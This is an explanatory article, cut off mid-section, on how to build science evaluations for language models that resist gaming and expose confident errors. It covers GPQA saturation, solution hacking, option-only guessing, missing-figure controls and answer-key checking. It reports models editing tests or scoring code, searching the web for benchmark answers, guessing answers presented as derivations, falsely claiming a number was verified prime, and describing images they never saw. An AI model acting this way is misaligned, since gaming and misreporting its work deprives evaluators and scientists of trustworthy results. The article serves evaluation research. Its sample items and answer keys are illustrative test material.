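# Testing scientific reasoning in AI: evaluations that resist gaming, and how to find and train away confident errors

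## What is being tested, and what counts as gaming or as a confident error?

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large bodies of text and write text in reply to a request. Scientists use them for more than looking things up: a chemist may ask one to suggest the next experiment, to read a set of measurements or to explain why a reaction slowed down. Developers try to find out whether a model can do these things by running evaluations, also known as benchmarks. An evaluation is a collection of items. Each item consists of a question or task and a rule for scoring the reply, and most items come with an answer key, the answer that the evaluation counts as correct. (The key can itself be wrong.)

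A model's test score is hard to interpret. The model may have remembered the right answer from its training, guessed it, or looked it up during the test, and the developer may have published only the results that make the product look good. Wrong answers are a separate problem because a model can write them in the same confident tone as right ones. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, advertised for STEM fellows to design "rigorous, hard-to-game evaluations" and to search systematically for places where models are "confidently wrong".

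### An enzyme with an unknown inhibitor

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. It binds a molecule, the substrate, in a pocket called the active site and turns it into product. The initial rate of the reaction, v, follows the Michaelis–Menten equation, v = Vmax·S/(Km + S), where S is the substrate concentration. Vmax is the rate the reaction approaches when there is enough substrate to keep every active site occupied, and Km is the substrate concentration at which the rate is half of Vmax.

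Now a chemist adds another substance and the reaction slows. The substance is an inhibitor, and suppose the chemist has narrowed its action down to two possibilities. A competitive inhibitor sits in the active site and keeps the substrate out:

v = Vmax·S / (Km(1 + I/Ki) + S)

A noncompetitive inhibitor binds equally well whether or not the substrate is in place, and an enzyme molecule that carries it does not work:

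v = (Vmax / (1 + I/Ki))·S / (Km + S)

I is the concentration of the inhibitor, and Ki is the inhibition constant. In *Inhibition of catechol-O-methyltransferase by natural pentacyclic triterpenes*, which fits both equations to measured rates, Ki is the dissociation constant of the enzyme–inhibitor complex. Without substrate, half of the enzyme molecules would carry inhibitor when I equals Ki, so a small Ki means tight binding. The equations differ in where the factor (1 + I/Ki) appears. *Comparing enzyme activity modifier equations* explains that a competitive inhibitor raises the apparent Km without changing Vmax, while a noncompetitive one lowers Vmax without changing Km.

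One measurement at one concentration can't show whether an inhibitor is competitive or noncompetitive if the chemist doesn't know Ki beforehand, which is usually the case. When S = Km and I = Ki, the rate is a third of Vmax if the inhibitor is competitive and a quarter if it is noncompetitive, compared with a half without inhibitor. But a measured rate of one third also fits a noncompetitive inhibitor whose Ki is twice I.

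### Three abilities

*Planning an experiment* means choosing what to do before there are any results. For the enzyme, a model limited to twelve measurements might have to choose substrate and inhibitor concentrations that would show whether the inhibitor is competitive. A good plan uses concentrations for which the two equations predict different results.

In *interpreting data*, the model starts with the results, here a table of twelve rates with the usual experimental noise. It has to name the equation they support, or reply that they don't decide it. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at OpenAI, includes a published item of this type. Researchers treat cells with a drug that blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I, and the RNA of a certain gene then appears as a band 2,000 units long, where the genome sequence predicts 2,300. When they add a second drug, trichostatin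 A, a strong band appears at 2,300. The model has to say what mainly drives the change in how the cell splices this RNA. The correct answer, according to the answer key, is the speed at which RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies the gene, moves along it.

*Reasoning about a mechanism* means working out from the parts of a system how the whole will behave. An example is explaining why flooding the mixture with substrate restores the full rate under a competitive inhibitor but not under a noncompetitive one. As S grows without limit, the rate tends to Vmax in the competitive equation and to Vmax/(1 + I/Ki) in the noncompetitive one. This is because enough substrate will crowd a competitive inhibitor out of the active site, but it doesn't displace an inhibitor that binds just as well with the substrate in place.

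These abilities overlap in real research, but there is some reason to score them separately, because models fail at them in different ways. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did so in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). Models left out steps and put others in the wrong order when planning laboratory procedures, and they did better on causal questions than on comparisons when interpreting results.

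### Recall and reasoning

Someone who doesn't know that both drugs affect the speed of RNA polymerase won't solve the splicing item, however carefully they look at the bands, so a failure might reflect either misinterpreted data or missing knowledge. Success is ambiguous too. A model that has memorized the textbook statement that competitive inhibitors raise Km and leave Vmax unchanged can answer most exam questions on the topic without using either equation. Science needs recall, but researchers want help with new problems, and textbooks don't yet contain the answers to those.

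Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, found that some questions in well-known science benchmarks need little deduction once a model has the right fact. They took facts from the written reasoning of other models and gave them to ordinary models along with the question. With that help, ordinary models could do at least 10% better than versions of themselves with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that recalling the right fact was a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it, since the reasoning-trained models were ahead again when both groups received the same facts.

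Another way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to keep the logic of a problem fixed and change the knowledge it needs. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built 144 such pairs of problems in *IsoSci*. In one pair, one problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the other is to find the acidity of a weak acid. Both require the solver to recall a formula, insert the values and compute. They compared five pairs of models, each with one model in a reasoning mode and one not. If the reasoning mode improves reasoning itself, its gains should appear on both problems in a pair. In 63 of the 69 cases with any gain, the gain appeared on only one problem.

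That figure probably overstates the role of knowledge. A model that already solves the gas problem without the reasoning mode can't improve on it, so an improvement on the acid problem counts as "knowledge-dependent" even if better reasoning produced it. Abdaljalil and colleagues therefore treat their ratio as an upper bound. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards (o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash among them), and the problems took three to five steps. Both studies make it risky to interpret a better score on a science test as better reasoning, but they can't show how much of a current model's improvement is recall.

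### What a rising score is evidence of

Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with tests of personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly don't assess construct validity and instead report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. One example in the review is a mathematics exam for students without calculators. Examiners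 choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on the exam is a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers.

The best-known science test of this period is GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. PhD-level experts wrote its multiple-choice questions so that a search engine would help little. Wang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, against 70% for experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for that model, reports 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions. By late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues were testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

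The scores really have risen. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports independent test scores of 96.1% and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in two settings, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's own testing. It puts expert accuracy at 65%, perhaps differing from the other expert figure because the two refer to different subsets of the questions, but the difference hardly matters when the model scores 96%. Guessing doesn't explain the result either. Blind guessing among four options would score 25% on average. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know about a fifth of the answers to score 39%, and about 95% of them to score 96%.

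GPQA Diamond scores can no longer separate good models from each other. The models in OpenAI's table range from 92.6% to 96.0%, a gap of about seven questions. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because scores have saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also describes GPQA as "clearly saturated".

High GPQA scores also don't show that the models can do what the chemist wants. GPQA consists of multiple-choice text questions, so it doesn't test whether a model can design an experiment or read a gel. The questions have also been public since 2023, so later models may have seen them or their answers before the test, a problem known as contamination. The same models do much worse on other benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA but 25% on the research tasks in *FrontierScience*. That contrast is somewhat unfair,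 because the builders of *FrontierScience* discarded or rewrote research tasks on which OpenAI's models did well. Still, OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, two life-science benchmarks. On questions about scientific images, the best model in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) scored 64%, with GPT-6 Astra just behind. *VIALS-AA* counts a task only if the model gets it right three times out of three, so 64% and 96% are not on the same scale, but a laboratory would presumably also want the right answer every time.

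### Gaming by the model and by the developer

Gaming is anything that raises a score without the ability the score is supposed to measure, whether or not there is bad intent. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly says of cheating by models that a solution undermines a measurement's validity if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule and could not have known better.

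A shortcut is any way for a model to get credit for an answer without using the ability under test. For the enzyme item, the simplest shortcut is to answer "competitive" every time, which succeeds half the time if the author balanced the cases and more often if the author happened to favour competitive inhibitors. Another shortcut is solution hacking, in which the model guesses, looks up or recalls an answer it was meant to derive. NIST cites a case from the company Scale AI, which caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

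A model can also attack the scorer, interfering with the marking instead of working on the question. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models edit the tests or the scoring code during software tasks, often successfully. Such attacks become possible once a model can run programs, which it must do to analyse real data. An author can remove a shortcut by rewriting the item, but to prevent an attack the evaluator has to put the scoring code and the answer key out of the model's reach.

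One way developers can game a test is to train a model on material that resembles the test's items, so that its score rises faster than its ability. This is hard to prove from outside. Li and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-32B-Thinking did far better on the science benchmark SciBench than its results on their whole suite would predict, and thought that developers may tune models for particular tests. A similar suspicion arose over ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle games with hidden rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it when the previous record was 7.8%, but improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 credits better reasoning, and nobody has shown that Anthropic trained on the test's own tasks.

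The developer can also choose what to report. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up and 38.3% in OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI has an argument for its version, since customers use a model together with the software around it. But its launch table for GPT-6 Astra compares the new model's 99.9% in OpenAI's set-up with the old model's 7.8% in the official one. A footnote discloses the set-up, but readers who skip it will attribute the whole gain to the model, though part of it came from the software.

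### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with measured confidence above a threshold, such as 90%. The evaluator needs to measure confidence as a number, such as the probability the model states when asked, rather than judge it from the model's tone. The evaluator also has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that makes the count of confident errors about as large or small as they like.

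Suppose a model is given the single enzyme measurement above, one third of Vmax with Ki unknown, and answers with 95% confidence that the inhibitor is competitive. This is a confident error if the inhibitor is noncompetitive. If it is competitive, the answer counts as correct, even though one measurement could not justify that confidence.

A model's stated confidence matters to a laboratory because it determines whether anyone checks the answer. In an invented example, an experiment to settle the type of inhibitor takes two days, and building on the wrong type wastes twenty. If p is the chance that the answer is right, going ahead without the experiment wastes 20 × (1 − p) days on average, so the experiment is worth running whenever p is below 90%. If the model wrongly answers "competitive" with 60% confidence, the laboratory runs the experiment and loses two days, but if it gives the same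 wrong answer with 95% confidence, the laboratory goes ahead without the experiment and loses twenty.

Skipping the check at 95% confidence is sensible as long as such answers are right 95% of the time. Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration. If the answers are calibrated, the expected loss from skipping the check is one day. If they are right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is six days, and the chemist can't tell from any single reply which case applies.

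## How do models get right answers without the intended reasoning?

A right answer can also mislead the chemist. A model that guessed correctly about this enzyme may guess wrong about the next one, and a score based only on final answers doesn't distinguish a guess from a derivation. But when a model writes out its work, someone can read it to see how the model reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used other models to read thousands of solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had human experts check those models' readings.

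### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues call a solution a hack if it reaches the correct final answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the ability that the problem targets. A method that differs from the reference solution isn't a hack if experts in the field would accept it. They ask three questions to decide a case. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem exists to test, or only an incidental one? Does it bypass the targeted ability or exercise it in another way? Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate is compatible with some of the conditions?

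On the item with twelve measured rates, a model might recall that substances of this kind usually inhibit competitively, fit the competitive equation, find the fit acceptable and answer "competitive". If that is correct, the model gets full credit without making the comparison that the item was written to test. It never tried the noncompetitive equation, which might have fitted just as well.

Five strategies kept coming up in the solutions:

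- Numerical search: the model closes in on a number by repeated trial where the problem calls for an analytical derivation.
- Enumeration: it goes through candidates and often stops at the first that fits.
- Pattern guessing: it extrapolates from a few cases. One model listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, decided that this looked like a known type of sequence and guessed the constant.
- Formula guessing: it writes down a formula from memory or because it looks plausible. One model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck on the tensions and "recalled" that the shape is a parabola, which is correct.
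- Answer guessing: it proposes an answer and checks that it fits, without ruling out others.

The last category covers all other hacks, such as dropping a stated constraint and solving the easier problem. About two thirds of the physics hacks were guessed formulas, and 60% of the chemistry hacks were guessed answers. Searching occurred mostly in mathematics, where a model can easily check a candidate answer.

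Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) served as judges. They saw each problem and solution but not the answer key, and a majority vote decided whether to flag the solution. The main collection held 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the frontier of academic knowledge. The judges flagged 28.3% of the contest solutions and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. They flagged 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy problems.

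These rates include wrong solutions, although a solution must be correct to meet the definition of a hack. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts in 60% of its solutions, but only 7% of those earned credit. So the rates rise with difficulty partly because models guess, usually wrongly, when they can't solve a problem. The relevant figure for interpreting a benchmark score is the share of *credited* answers that are hacks, which ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

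Derivation-adjusted accuracy gives credit only for answers that are correct and not hacked:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − hacked share of correct answers)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the judges flagged 21.0% of those answers, which leaves 48.1 × 0.79 = 38.0%. The adjustment costs it the first place:

| Model | Accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers | Adjusted accuracy |
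|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Gemini's 8.2% isn't quite comparable with the other figures, because Gemini was one of the three judges and no judge voted on its own solutions. Both remaining judges had to agree to flag a Gemini solution, while two votes out of three were enough to flag one from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3.

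Why models do this is an open question. Ren and colleagues conjecture that models learn it in training. When developers reward a model for a matching final answer, a lucky search earns the same reward as a proof, and both earn more than giving up. They haven't tested this with a training experiment. They also suspect that the form of the answer matters, because a model can search for an integer more easily than for a formula. The hack rate was 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is one of the hardest in the collection.

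### How good are the judges?

For the human check, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions as hacked or clean, one expert per solution, and later reviewed their own labels. Because no two experts labelled the same solution, we don't know how often they would agree, and the study treats some cases as borderline even for experts.

Against these labels, the judges found 61% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They agreed with the experts 75% of the time, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed 65% of the time. When the judges missed hacks, they tended to check whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the work had been done. For example, one model claimed to have verified exhaustively that a number was prime, although it equals 23² × 1867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, while the expert did the arithmetic.

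Ren and colleagues call all their hack rates lower bounds because the judges missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. I don't think that follows, because the sample was deliberately chosen to contain a high proportion of suspicious solutions.

Only clean solutions can cause false alarms, so false alarms increase with the share of clean solutions. With these error rates, the judges would overcount hacks wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks. The error rates also don't carry over to the full collection. At those rates, the judges would have flagged 17% of Kimi K3's solutions even if all of them had been clean, but they flagged only 12.3%.

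The appendix contains a better argument that automatic judging probably undercounts hacks overall. It uses expert labels to estimate how often solutions flagged and not flagged by an earlier, single judge were hacks, then weights the two rates by each group's share of the whole collection. For the three strongest models, this raises the estimated hack rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. But this estimate covers all solutions, right and wrong, so it doesn't establish 8.2% or 44.1% as a minimum hack rate for the credited ones.

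### Is a search for six primes a hack?

One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a local numerical search instead of the number-theoretic derivation the problem was meant to elicit.

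This is disputable. A whole number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The study's own guidelines allow testing candidates where that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. Many mathematicians would probably solve the problem the same way.

The paper's answer is that a step should be judged by its role in the solution, not by the technique it uses. Two chemistry solutions illustrate this. In both, the model had to identify a metal salt and tried out candidate compounds. In the first, it derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the second, it remembered thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, but never computed the figure for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), even though the mass fraction was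 included to distinguish between them.

The distinction works well for the salts but less well for the primes, because it depends on knowing what a problem was meant to test, and the paper doesn't give the intended derivation for the primes. Someone who only wants the factors has no reason to object to the search. Adjusted accuracy therefore depends on how the judges interpret each problem's purpose, which they have to infer when the problem's author didn't record it.

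### Forbidding shortcuts

If models can derive the answers they now guess, they should do so when told not to guess. Ren and colleagues tested this with three models and 1,008 attempts at contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam. Under their strictest instruction, the model must name its method in advance, avoid the shortcuts, and mark each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step is a guess, the model must write that it can't solve the problem rigorously.

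Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and abstention rose from 0 to 22.5%. Adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The paper concludes that most of the lost score had never reflected real ability, because otherwise the models would have replaced their hacks with derivations and adjusted accuracy would have risen.

The fall in credited hacks, from 6.8% of attempts to 2.0%, accounts for only 4.8 of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy. The other 3.4 points were answers of the kind that the judges had accepted as properly derived. Adjusted accuracy hardly moved for Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.2% to 42.6%) but fell from 41.2% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, presumably because Claude gave up on problems it could have solved.

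A milder instruction, which allows searching when that is the proper method, did better. It cut the hack rate from 22.3% to 12.6% and left adjusted accuracy at 35.1%. On contest mathematics, an instruction to prove that the answer is necessary raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models seem to have taken shortcuts there that they didn't need.

The hack rate may also be falling because the model is writing text that looks more like a derivation, without deriving the answer. The instructions it follows come from the same expert labels as the judges' prompt, and the judges are worst at detecting hacks that resemble derivations.

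### Guessing among answer options

A multiple-choice item lets a model earn credit with no derivation at all. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among m options for the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/m

A model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. With ten options it would score 46%. Turning the formula round gives the share it knows:

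k = (score − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

This assumes that the model either knows the answer or has no idea. If it can exclude two wrong options on every item it doesn't know, the same model scores 70%. It may exclude them using real knowledge of the subject, but it may also use cues in how they were worded, for instance when one option is visibly the odd one out.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without seeing the question. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions with four options, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for chance. On SuperGPQA, a larger benchmark related to GPQA, it scored 34%, compared with 10% for chance. On MMMU-Pro,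 which asks about images, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question.

MMLU-Pro's builders added answer options partly to make guessing harder. Yet by the formula above, the trained model scores like a test-taker who knows 34% of the answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 19% on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the correct one easier to spot.

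None of this proves that ordinary models use these cues. The trained model had practised on items from the same benchmarks, and without that practice it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that sees the question may also not need the cues. Removing the options gives better evidence. Chandak and colleagues selected 126 GPQA Diamond questions that have one clear answer even without options, and had models write their own answers. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%.

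Shortcuts may not account for all of that drop. Options also help a model that works through the problem, because a result that isn't among them signals a mistake. Chandak and colleagues saw models start again for this reason. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be quite different for those that now score 96%.

### Answering without seeing the figure

In a missing-input control, evaluators remove the figures from questions about them and measure how much of a model's score remains. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, one of them about microscopy images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail and reasoned from the description.

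The percentage overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives a correction that subtracts the chance score from both results:

corrected retention = (score without figure − chance) / (score with figure − chance)

Corrected retention is the ratio of k without the figure to k with it, using the guessing formula. The correction makes a large difference on the four-option questions about scientific figures in *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 67.3% with the figure and 34.5% without it, so its retention was 51% before the correction and 22% after. InternVL3.5-38B scored 38.6% with the figure and 33.5% without it. Its corrected retention was still 63%, so the figures helped it little.

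Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that result, so the model must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a text-only model scored 55.3% on a mixed set of X-ray questions and three models given the images scored between 58.2% and 68.8%.

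Newer models also answer some image-based questions correctly without seeing the images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Across all models, 35.5% of answers were correct with the images and 21.0% without, even though the builders had removed or revised questions that a model could answer from the text. Without the images, the models pointed out the missing evidence and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of replies, though this figure might be higher in normal use because the prompt asked for an answer. For ten of the models, the versions with and without images also differed in details such as the formatting of options, but the accuracy gap was similar, at 16.8 percentage points, in six models with matching questions and answer keys.

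The wording of the control also affects scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they let it assume that it had one. Telling a model that the figure is missing can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text alone. Models can also score low without the figure because they decline to answer, which is probably what happened on the climate benchmark *MMClima* (2026). GPT-5 scored 76% on its multiple-choice questions with the figure and 9% with only the caption and legend, but on yes/no questions it fell to 3% without the figure, where random guessing would score about 50%. If GPT-5 was declining to answer, these results are weak evidence about whether the text contains usable cues.

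Repeating each question helps to distinguish answers based on cues from lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning about everyday scenes, a model that couldn't see the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 tasks all three times.

*MicroVQA* (2025), the microscopy benchmark, defends questions that a model can answer without seeing the picture. Its example is asking what colour the grass is. "Green" is a good guess without the picture, but the question is still about the picture, and a model that has the picture may well look at it. A model's score without the picture shows what it could get from the text, but doesn't show how it reaches its answers when it has the picture.

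In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model trained on questions about surgical images named the surgeon's action correctly 79.4% of the time with the image and 72.6% without it. On questions with fewer verbal hints, it scored only 29.7% even with the image. Some of those questions may just be harder, but such a large drop suggests that the model relied mainly on the wording. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers one explanation for how training could produce such models. If the text is usually enough to predict the answer, a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it.

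Even when a model has the figure and picks the right option, it may have misread the experiment. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare 15 models' explanations with the figures on 251 questions. Depending on the model, 8.4% to 56.6% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error. In one, Qwen3.5-4B chose the correct type of T cell but assigned the treated samples to the markers of the control group. Counting only answers with the necessary facts right also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini on answers alone (72.1% to 71.3%) but lower when the facts also had to be right (57.4% to 62.5%).

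## How is a science question built and checked?

An author can remove many of these shortcuts while drafting an item. The author first writes one sentence stating the ability to be tested, then lists other ways to reach the credited answer. For the chemist's inhibitor, the ability might be to tell from measured rates which of the two equations holds, and then use that equation to predict an unmeasured rate. The wrong routes include assuming "competitive" out of habit and assuming that the inhibitor slows the reaction by the same factor at every substrate concentration. Writing this down also means later judges don't have to guess what the item was for, which was the problem with the six primes.

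### Finding a correct answer

The author then needs a source of truth that settles the answer independently of the author's opinion. A simulator is usually the easiest option. For the enzyme, the author picks a mechanism and values for Vmax, Km and Ki, and a program computes the rates. The answer key is then correct, provided that the program has no bugs and the question describes the simulated system correctly. But real enzymes often depart from the textbook equations. For real measurements, the source of truth can be a record of how the data were made. If a technician adds a known competitive inhibitor to the tube and notes it, the author doesn't have to infer the mechanism from noisy rates.

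A newly published experiment can also supply the answer. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) took 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, a date they chose to fall after the training data of the models they tested. Experts extracted the set-up, measurements and result from each paper, and the model has to predict the result from the set-up. The work cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task. Once developers train models on newer text, those models may have already seen the results.

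A measured result may be impossible to predict, even if it is correct. Sehwag and colleagues gave the tasks to a separate group of experts, who got about 20% right overall, but only about 5% of those they considered least predictable without running the experiment. Failing tasks like those is weak evidence that a model reasons poorly.

### Choosing an answer format

If the enzyme item asks only for the type of inhibitor, guessing between two types earns half the credit on average. Asking for a number, an expression or a short phrase removes most of the credit from guessing. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used exact short answers for 76% of their 2,500 questions and at least five options for the rest. They also encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding options, if a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

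The models in *SciPredict* generally did worse on free-form questions than on multiple choice, and worse still on numerical ones. Each task came in the format that suited it, so the numerical questions may have been harder, and the drop may not come entirely from models losing the chance to guess from a list of options.

### An enzyme item and its twin

In an invented item that follows these steps, an enzyme obeys the Michaelis–Menten equation and an inhibitor is either competitive or noncompetitive. Given four rates, the test-taker must work out a fifth, the rate at 60 µM substrate with the same amount of inhibitor. An answer within 2 units of the key counts as correct.

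A twin item is a copy with one fact changed so that the correct answer changes. In this twin, only the last of the four rates is different:

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at 20 µM, no inhibitor | 50 | 50 |
| Rate at 380 µM, no inhibitor | 95 | 95 |
| Rate at 20 µM, with inhibitor | 25 | 25 |
| Rate at 380 µM, with inhibitor | 86.4 | 47.5 |
| Answer key: rate at 60 µM, with inhibitor | 50 | 37.5 |

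The two rates without inhibitor give Vmax = 100 and Km = 20 µM. In the original question, the inhibited rates fit an unchanged Vmax and an apparent Km of 60 µM, so the inhibitor is competitive and the answer is 100 × 60/(60 + 60) = 50. In the twin, the inhibited rates fit a Vmax of 50 and an unchanged Km, so the inhibitor is noncompetitive and the answer is 50 × 60/(20 + 60) = 37.5.

A model that always assumes competitive inhibition can work out an apparent Km of 60 µM from the rate of 25 alone, and it answers 50 both times. A model that sees the rate halved at 20 µM and halves it everywhere answers 37.5 both times. Each gets one of the two items right, so scoring the items separately would give each model half credit. If the evaluator gives credit only for solving both, neither model gets any. A model that has memorized the original's answer also fails on the twin. Drawing a straight line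 between the two inhibited rates gives about 32 and 27.5, which are both wrong.

A twin question only catches methods that stop working when its fact is changed. A model that tries thousands of parameter values until a curve fits will solve both the original and the twin. Whether that is a problem depends on which ability the question writer wrote down at the start as the one to test.

### Taking information away

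Question writers can also use the previous section's missing-input controls to improve a question before release. Without the four rates, models should almost never match the answer key. If they do, something in the wording reveals the answer, and the writer can reword the question. Rewording doesn't always work, as Han and colleagues' questions about images showed.

Removing one fact is often more informative. Without the rate of 86.4, the enzyme item has no single answer, because 50 and 37.5 both fit the remaining facts. A model that still answers "50" has assumed a mechanism that the question doesn't establish.

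Mathematicians have built a test out of such cases. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, which has 99 problems that lack an assumption or contradict themselves. The mathematicians found these problems when quality checks showed they were unsolvable. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. The best model, GLM-5, did so on just under half of the problems, and the Qwen3 models on less than 3%. More computation improved the models' results on the solvable problems but not on these. An evaluator has to mix such items with sound ones, because a model that objected to everything would otherwise get full marks.

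### Who checks the key?

Question writers have trouble finding mistakes in their own answer keys by rereading them. A stronger check is to have a second expert solve the question without seeing the key, because two people working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. An expert who reads the writer's solution first may repeat its mistake.

Experts who took GPQA matched the answer key only about 70% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure how many mismatches were the experts' mistakes and how many were errors in the key. If models now match 96% of the keys on GPQA Diamond, at most about 4% of those keys can be wrong, unless the models share the question writers' mistakes or have memorized wrong keys, which is a real possibility with public questions.

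For *FrontierScience*, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 former olympiad medallists and team coaches to write the short-answer problems and 45 scientists to write the research tasks. Each short-answer problem had at least one independent reviewer, and each research task had at least two. Reviewers read each question with its answer and explanation instead of solving it blind. If the writer and reviewer couldn't agree, the question was dropped. A final review cut the set from more than 700 questions to the 160 chosen for publication.

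*Humanity's Last Exam* was much larger, with nearly 1,000 contributors and a $500,000 prize fund. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed (for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing). Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. In the first round, one to three people with graduate degrees in the field reviewed each question and suggested improvements. Organisers and trained experts then approved the final set. The company FutureHouse, which later audited the benchmark, pointed out that reviewers didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take them more than five minutes.

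Both *FrontierScience* and *Humanity's Last Exam* therefore used models to decide which questions were hard enough. This has a side effect on the keys.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

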